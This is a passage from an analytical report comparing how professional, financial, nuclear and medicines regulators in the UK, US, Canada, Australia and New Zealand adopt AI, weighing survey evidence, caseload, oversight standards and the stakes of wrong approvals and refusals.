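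### What the surveys measured

Figures on how many regulators use AI are usually treated with too little care. CLEAR and Tyler Technologies, a company that sells software to government agencies, ran a survey in February 2024. Hines, Jackson and Teeters, in *Perspectives on Online Public Engagement*, report that 8% of respondents said their organisation used AI and 9% said it planned to adopt some within two years.

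The survey went to more than 7,000 people from over 400 member organisations, and 69 replied, a response rate below 1%. At that size, 8% of respondents is five or six people. Seventy per cent of respondents were in the United States and 28% in Canada. Because the survey counted individuals, several colleagues could have answered for the same agency. People interested in technology may also have been more likely to respond.

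The question was also narrow, asking about AI that helps an organisation interact with licensees or the public, such as a chatbot or an automated phone line. A board that used AI to summarise every case file could truthfully have answered no. So the 8% figure doesn't measure how many regulators use AI in casework, and it is now almost three years old. Two of the report's three authors worked for Tyler, which may explain the enthusiasm for chatbots in its recommendations, though the authors also called for a larger survey.

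A later white paper, GRCS Partners' *Preparing for AI*, reports that 64% of organisations are exploring or working on generative AI, 21% have reached pilots or deployment, and 90% plan to explore or use AI agents within two to three years. These figures come from a Capgemini study of public-sector organisations in general. The white paper's own research on regulators consisted of interviews with nine people in regulation, technology and information security, including Hines, lead author of the earlier survey. CLEAR's *New Resource*, which announced the paper to members, correctly describes it as drawing on interviews, but a hurried reader could easily mistake the 64% for a finding about licensing boards.

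In the interviews, George Plytas, an operations and IT leader, advised regulators to assume that up to half of their staff already use AI in some way. That figure is a guess, but Andrew Norton, a chief information officer, said he had found staff subscriptions to unapproved tools, cut them off and offered Microsoft's Copilot instead. A ban without an approved alternative might have led staff to hide their AI use. The white paper also warns that vendors often switch on AI features in software an agency already owns, so a regulator can start using AI without anyone deciding to.

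Canadian evidence is somewhat firmer. *Regulating in a Digital Age* drew on 12 interviews and a national survey with 119 respondents. Most regulators were acting on the risks that technology creates in professional practice, but their adoption of new technology for their own work varied. This fits the published documents, in which regulators have said more about their licensees' tools than about their own. Participants were optimistic that technology, including AI, could improve regulation.

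### Why the rules differ

Caseload probably explains more of the difference between regulators' rules than attitudes do. The Solicitors Regulation Authority started looking at legal AI products during a surge in complaints. The General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, assessed 25% more concerns at triage in 2025, according to Kingsley Napley, while its case examiners sent 184 cases to a tribunal. A regulator that triages far more cases than it sends to a tribunal gives up little by banning AI from final deliberations, but a lot by banning it from triage. Professional Services Review faces less of this pressure because it takes referrals from Medicare's administrators rather than complaints from the public.

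Ahpra had a heavy workload but was still keeping AI out of its regulatory functions in early 2024, so caseload alone does not explain how regulators' rules differ. Its reasons may have included the nursing-complaints tool's poor results on Australian data and the doctors' objections to predictive analytics.

A regulator's statute can affect its rules on AI through the secrecy it requires and the kind of decisions it assigns. Professional Services Review cites both the secrecy provisions of the Health Insurance Act and its decision-makers' discretion. Its scheme depends on practitioners judging other practitioners, so a machine's opinion would be out of place. Much of the Tax Practitioners Board's registration work involves checking qualifications and experience, which software can handle more easily. The Board still has to decide whether an applicant is a fit and proper person, and nothing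 in its statement suggests that AI does that.

The contrast between these two agencies probably comes from how easily each can check a prediction. If a model flags a tax agent, an auditor can compare the returns with bank records to see whether the flag was right. If a model rated a doctor's clinical decisions as inappropriate, the agency could check the rating only against the opinions of other doctors, which the law already asks for. Sensitive files also make regulators cautious, but sensitivity alone can't explain the contrast, because tax records are confidential too and the Board still analyses large volumes of data.

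Small regulators have a different problem, which is a lack of resources. In the survey by Hines and colleagues, 61% of respondents named a lack of IT resources as a barrier to new technology and 59% named money, compared with 43% who named policies, laws or regulations. Almost half of respondents worked for bodies with fewer than 10,000 people on the register. According to the GRCS white paper, some regulators still rely on paper files and fax machines. Such a board may have no AI policy because it has never planned to buy an AI system, but its panel members may be pasting their notes into a free one.

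## How financial, safety and other regulators differ

Most bodies that license banks, reactors and medicines promise, as professional regulators do, that people will make the decisions. They differ in how much AI may do before a decision is made. Professional Services Review keeps AI out of its casework, while the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is building AI into both its licensing and its supervision of financial firms.

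### AI agents at the Financial Conduct Authority

The FCA uses AI for some modest tasks. According to its page on its approach to AI, predictive AI gives staff information as they handle enquiries, and a voice bot directs consumers to the right organisation. Its work programme for 2026/27 is more ambitious. The FCA is developing its own tool to speed up authorisations, its word for licensing firms. After what it called successful testing, it also planned to start using generative AI to review the documents firms send in.

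In the speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026), the FCA's chief executive said the regulator was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" that would speed up its monitoring of wholesale markets. By October the FCA was planning to become an "agentic regulator" that automates more of its supervision and intervenes sooner, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*.

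In a draft speech for a City of London dinner on 22 October 2026, Nikhil Rathi suggested that AI agents could review cases, combine firms' returns with the FCA's intelligence, and flag gaps or worrying details for staff, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026). He gave no timetable. Human specialists would still judge whether someone was using AI to manipulate a market and whether a problem threatened the wider financial system.

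Those are hard judgments, but neither decides whether a particular firm may trade. For decisions that do, the FCA makes a looser promise, that its people will remain "at the heart of decision-making". An officer who merely agreed with the tool could satisfy that promise, as they could Ahpra's phrase about data "supporting" human decisions.

The FCA defines the division of labour more precisely. Its staff supply the judgment and use AI mainly for "pulling out facts and analysing unstructured text". But choosing which facts to pull out also takes some judgment. Suppose a firm applies to manage pensions, and its 900-page application shows that the proposed compliance director left two earlier employers shortly before each collapsed. A tool asked for the directors' past jobs could list both correctly without linking them to the collapses, and an officer who read only the list would see an experienced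 candidate.

Rathi's main reason for using AI is that threats now move faster than regulators do. Lyon (2026), in *Threats to financial system 'on steroids' after AI boom, FCA chief warns*, quotes him urging regulators not to take "an analogue approach in a digital age". Another reason is the volume of data. The FCA's large data sets grow by a billion rows a day, which would take someone reading one row a second almost 32 years to read. The NMC receives hundreds of new referrals a month, and its staff could read every one. A nursing regulator could therefore, with effort, follow a rule that a human must look at everything, but a regulator that watches markets could not.

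This argument is strong for market monitoring but doesn't apply to licensing, because people can read a firm's application. The case for AI in licensing rests on speed and cost. The FCA kept its budgeted headcount flat for 2026/27, so if its new tools flag more concerns, roughly the same number of people will have to look into them.

The FCA licenses firms, but it also approves their senior managers and can ban individuals from working in finance. A banned banker loses a career, as does a nurse who is struck off. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 requires that at least one of the people deciding such penalties did not help to establish the evidence. If one AI tool assembled the case for the investigators and then summarised it for the decision-makers, both groups would depend on the same selection of facts, even though the people were still separate.

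### Looking for breaches and testing the tools

AI is easier to justify where staff can easily repeat its work. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces UK consumer law, has built agents that go through shopping websites as a customer would. They look for practices such as drip pricing, where a site shows a low price and adds compulsory fees on the way to the checkout. The agents' work helped the CMA open investigations into eight businesses and send advisory letters to 100 more, according to the DRCF (2026), a forum through which the CMA, the FCA and two other regulators cooperate. An investigator who doubts a finding can visit the same website and check whether the fee appears. However, the regulators haven't published the number of false alarms, so outsiders can't tell how much checking the 108 cases required.

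The FCA ran a similar pilot on "sludge", meaning designs that obstruct customers, such as a subscription that is hard to cancel. Language models simulated different kinds of consumer and completed many checks quickly. But they sometimes misread web pages, and the FCA concluded that human review was still essential.

The four regulators have also developed ways to test AI tools before relying on them. Staff write questions about a set of documents, agree on the right answers, and pass or fail the tool on how closely its answers match theirs. The DRCF reports that preparing the answers takes a long time and that the method works best where the technical requirements are easy to state. The method would show whether a tool can find the amount of capital in a firm's accounts, but it would be much less useful for testing whether a tool can identify a director who is unfit to run the firm, because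 experienced officers may disagree about the right answer.

Some of the regulators' staff write prompts that forbid the model to draw conclusions. The officer is then probably less tempted to copy the model's judgment, because it gives no explicit recommendation. Such a prompt wouldn't have helped in the compliance director's case, because the misleading list contained no conclusion.

The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, uses AI to help its people "get to the heart of a case faster, whilst decisions remain human". Identifying the central issue can be most of the work. In the nurse's case, the issue was the two nearly identical boxes, and a tool that presented it as arithmetic would have misled the panel before anyone decided anything.

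### Reactors and medicines

Britain's nuclear regulator has been far more cautious, at least in what it has published. In April 2025 the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) answered a freedom of information request about its use of AI. ONR's *Use of Generative AI* (2025) describes a small trial in "low-risk use cases", with a £60,000 budget for the year. Staff would try Microsoft Copilot, a government communications tool called Assist and the commercial writing tool QuillBot to prepare and summarise text. The trial aimed to improve regulation and efficiency. ONR had no separate AI strategy and no plans for one.

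That answer is 20 months old, and ONR may have gone further since. ONR also didn't define "low-risk", and the risk of summarising depends on the document. Somebody will probably notice if Copilot leaves something out of the minutes of a staff meeting, but leaving out the one test in which a cooling pump failed could affect an inspector's view of whether a reactor is safe. ONR didn't say which judgments it reserves for inspectors, perhaps because nobody had asked.

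The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved faster, giving all its staff a generative AI tool called Elsa in June 2025. The agency said Elsa could summarise reports of side effects and compare drug labels, and that staff were already using it to speed up reviews of clinical trial plans and choose sites for inspection. In December 2025 the FDA added AI agents for tasks including reviewing products before they go on sale. Using them was optional, and the agency said human oversight was built in. The FDA's scientists still decide whether a drug is safe and effective enough to approve. Some employees told CNN in July 2025 that Elsa had invented studies. A reviewer can catch that kind of error by looking for the study, but the search takes up some of the time the tool saved.

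The FDA is less cautious than ONR, probably more because their work differs than because the possible harm does. A bad drug can injure people across a whole country, so concern about harm alone would have made the FDA at least as cautious. The FDA receives well over a million reports of suspected side effects a year, many in a similar form, and it can compare a tool's summaries with those that people wrote. A nuclear regulator assesses a handful of large projects, each with its own design, and has few past cases on which to test a tool.

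### What is at stake in a wrong answer

The people a mistake would hurt are often not the people who take part in the case:

| Decision | Harmed by a wrong approval | Harmed by a wrong refusal | Can correct the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's licence | Her patients | The nurse | The nurse |
| Investment firm's authorisation | Its customers, and sometimes other firms | Its owners and staff | The firm |
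| New drug | People who take it | Patients who need it, and the manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| Nuclear reactor | Workers and neighbours | The operator, and electricity customers | The operator |

Sending an AI summary to the person concerned protects well against wrong refusals but badly against wrong approvals. The nurse has every reason to point out that the pharmacist's email is missing. A drug manufacturer has no such reason to point out that the summary of its application leaves out a trial in which several patients suffered liver damage. Since a safety regulator fears wrong approvals most, it needs somebody on its own side to read the trial.

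Both the law and the stakes are different when a regulator's decision threatens someone's livelihood. Courts expect a fairer procedure when someone may lose a profession, and the UK's special safeguards on automated decisions protect individuals, not companies. If software alone refused a company a licence, the company would have no right under data protection law to request human review, though a self-employed adviser applying in her own name might. The company could still argue that the law gave the decision to the regulator, not to a program. It could usually afford to make that case, and it could apply again. By contrast, a nurse whom a panel wrongly suspends for a year cannot recover the lost time.

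However, companies have secrets that nurses generally don't. A drug application may describe a manufacturing process worth billions to a rival, and parts of a reactor's file could help an attacker. The 2000 Act makes it a crime to disclose a firm's confidential information except in permitted circumstances. Financial and medicines regulators therefore have strong reasons to control where their AI tools run. The FDA said that Elsa's models did not train on data that companies submitted. The FCA is developing its authorisation tool internally and connecting it to its existing systems. This suits confidential files, although the FCA didn't give secrecy as the reason.

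Regulators are also more tempted to rely on summaries of technical documents than of disciplinary files. A panel can set aside a day or two to read the nurse's 600 pages. The evidence for a reactor or a new drug can run to many thousands of pages of engineering or statistics, and no single person reads all of it even without AI. Specialists each take a part and report to whoever decides. An AI summary replaces or supplements the specialists' summaries, so what it misses should be compared with what they miss. But a specialist who finds something odd in one chapter can ask a colleague about another, and can refuse to sign.

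Large firms increasingly write such documents with AI. Rathi cited studies suggesting that more than 80% of financial firms are already adopting it. If a firm uses a model to write its anti-money-laundering plan, and the FCA uses the same model or a similar one to review it, the review may miss gaps left in the writing. A regulator could guard against this by planting gaps in old plans and checking whether its tool finds them.

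### One standard for every regulator

New Zealand has tried to give all these bodies the same guidance. The Ministry for Regulation's *Responsible AI in Action* (2026) is for the leaders of any regulatory organisation, whether it licenses builders or protects conservation land, and it divides work between people and AI by type of decision. People make licensing decisions, take enforcement action, assess compliance and decide anything that someone might appeal or challenge. AI is most appropriate for tasks that don't require judging whether a person or organisation is suitable, such as sorting applications by risk indicators, checking whether they are complete, comparing data with known rules, and flagging inconsistencies for a person to examine.

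The Ministry for Regulation leaves weighing evidence and applying the law to people, on the grounds that AI finds statistical patterns and does not understand context, use discretion or weigh legal and ethical considerations. The companion guide calls this "slow work", as opposed to the "fast work" of scanning, sorting and summarising. The claim that AI can't handle context is getting harder to defend as models improve, but the rule against sub-delegation supports much the same limit however good they become.

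Limits on AI work better when they are set by type of decision than by regulator, because a body like the FCA licenses both firms and people. But sorting applicants by risk is hard to call a low-risk use, because a risk indicator predicts whether an applicant is suitable. The harm it can do depends on what the regulator uses it for, as with the nurse's score of 82.

The Ministry asks for more from human review than most of the professional regulators do. It warns that automation bias can defeat a formal review. It says reviewers should be able to defend a decision independently of what the AI suggested, and regulators should periodically examine how reviewers behave as well as how the software performs. The Ministry also worries that staff who let a tool do their reasoning for years may become worse at it, and that a regulator might not notice until it met a case the tool couldn't handle.

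The Ministry's standard for vendors is harder to apply. It says that when AI informs decisions about people's rights, the vendor should be able to explain why the system produces its outputs, in terms the decision-makers understand. Read strictly, this would rule out most language models, yet they power the kind of assistant that the guidance holds up as an example. The Ministry also says regulators should concentrate on what a system produces in practice, which is a more workable test.

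One of those examples comes from the Department of Conservation, which decides who may carry out activities on public conservation land. Its staff had to search policy documents hundreds of pages long, many of them scanned, and applications piled up. Since June 2025 they have been able to question an assistant that cites the official documents in its answers. About 30 of the 80 to 100 potential users have used it repeatedly. Staff say they spend less time searching, but the Ministry gives no measurements of time or accuracy.

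This seems a sensible place to start, because an officer can check the cited page. The Department also values the assistant for filling gaps in new employees' knowledge, which is riskier because new employees are the least likely to realise that the tool has missed a relevant rule.

Hutt City Council, near Wellington, uses AI to summarise correspondence and help sort compliance cases. It assumed this would save about 30 minutes per person per day and has partly achieved that, judging from usage data and staff surveys. Some of the gain came from not filling vacant roles. That is a legitimate saving for ratepayers, but it weakens the usual argument that AI frees staff to spend longer on difficult cases, because time saved by leaving roles vacant isn't available for those cases.

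The guidance ends with a checklist of 24 items. Leaders should be able to answer yes to every item before going ahead, and should pause if they can't. They should be able to explain the tool in plain language to a minister, a court or the person affected, switch it off, and reconstruct afterwards how a decision was reached. Under section 23 of New Zealand's Official Information Act 1982, a person affected by a decision can ask how the agency reached it, and the Ministry advises regulators to document AI's role so that they can answer. Such a record would have helped the Canadian applicants who suspected that software had influenced their refusals.

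The Ministry has mostly standardised the questions for regulators to answer. One is whether the level of oversight matches the level of risk, and a regulator of hairdressers and a regulator of chemical plants could both answer yes while doing very different things. This flexibility is probably unavoidable in a standard for all regulators, but it lets a regulator under pressure decide that its risks are low. Practice is also well behind the guidance. In a 2025 census, 67% of New Zealand's public servants had never tried AI for work, and only 12% used it daily or weekly.

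### Ministers want faster decisions

Political leaders have pressed regulators to make decisions faster. On 17 March 2025 Rachel Reeves, then Britain's chancellor, told the main regulators that they would face targets and twice-yearly reviews of how they streamline decisions, as part of a plan for economic growth. The government had also committed to funding regulators' AI capabilities. In the United States, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in May 2025 to set an 18-month limit for deciding applications to build and operate new reactors.

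*Government Pressure on Regulators Could Prompt Premature AI Adoption*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, argues that such pressure will backfire because regulators with targets to meet will turn to AI before they are ready. It predicts that some decisions will rest on invented facts or on reasoning that nobody can explain, and that others will treat similar applicants differently. Those who lose will seek judicial review on the grounds that the decision was irrational or unfair, or that the regulator ignored its own published policy. The courts will fill up, and the whole process may end up slower than before.

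Each step in Jenner & Block's forecast is plausible, but the firm doesn't provide a count of cases. Experience in Canada suggests that the surge may be smaller than it expects. Applicants there who complained about immigration software mostly lost, while those who pointed to a gap in the officer's reasons often won. If that pattern holds in Britain, a regulator that uses AI to find documents and then writes proper reasons faces little extra risk of losing a challenge, but one that saves time on the reasons faces a high risk with or without AI.

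Regulators are also more likely to be sued over refusals than over approvals. A company that loses a licence worth millions has the money and the motive to sue. Future customers of a badly run investment firm don't know they have reason to sue, and patients learn that a drug is dangerous only after taking it. Neighbours and campaigners sometimes challenge the approval of a power station, but they are the exception. A hurried regulator that worried mainly about being taken to court would therefore check its refusals more carefully than its approvals. Ministers who want growth add to this imbalance.

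The best reply to the lawyers is that delay also hurts people, though its victims are harder to see. Suppose a new drug would prevent 50 deaths a year. Using AI to cut three months from the review would save about 12 lives, but suppose it also raised the chance of missing a fatal side effect by one percentage point. If that side effect would kill 500 people before anyone withdrew the drug, the added risk amounts to five expected deaths, and the faster review is worth having. If it would kill 2,000, the added risk amounts to 20 expected deaths, more than the 12 lives saved. The decision depends on how much the tool raises the chance of a missed side effect, which a regulator can estimate only by testing its reviewers with and without the tool.

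Thalidomide shows why missing evidence matters so much. In 1960 a manufacturer applied to sell the drug in the United States, where an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the safety evidence inadequate and asked for more, and each request restarted the 60 days. Late in 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, which eventually affected more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Kelsey had objected because the application didn't prove the drug was safe, not because she had found a false statement about birth defects. A good summary of the same application could have made it look more complete than it was.

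Regulators can gain some speed without automating officers' judgments. If an officer first opens an application after six weeks and finds that a certificate is missing, the applicant has lost those six weeks. Software could report the gap on the day the application arrives, and the applicant could check whether it was right. But ministers should be careful how they measure the improvement. If they count waiting time only from when an application is complete, a regulator can meet its target by letting the software reject more applications as incomplete, while applicants wait as long as before.
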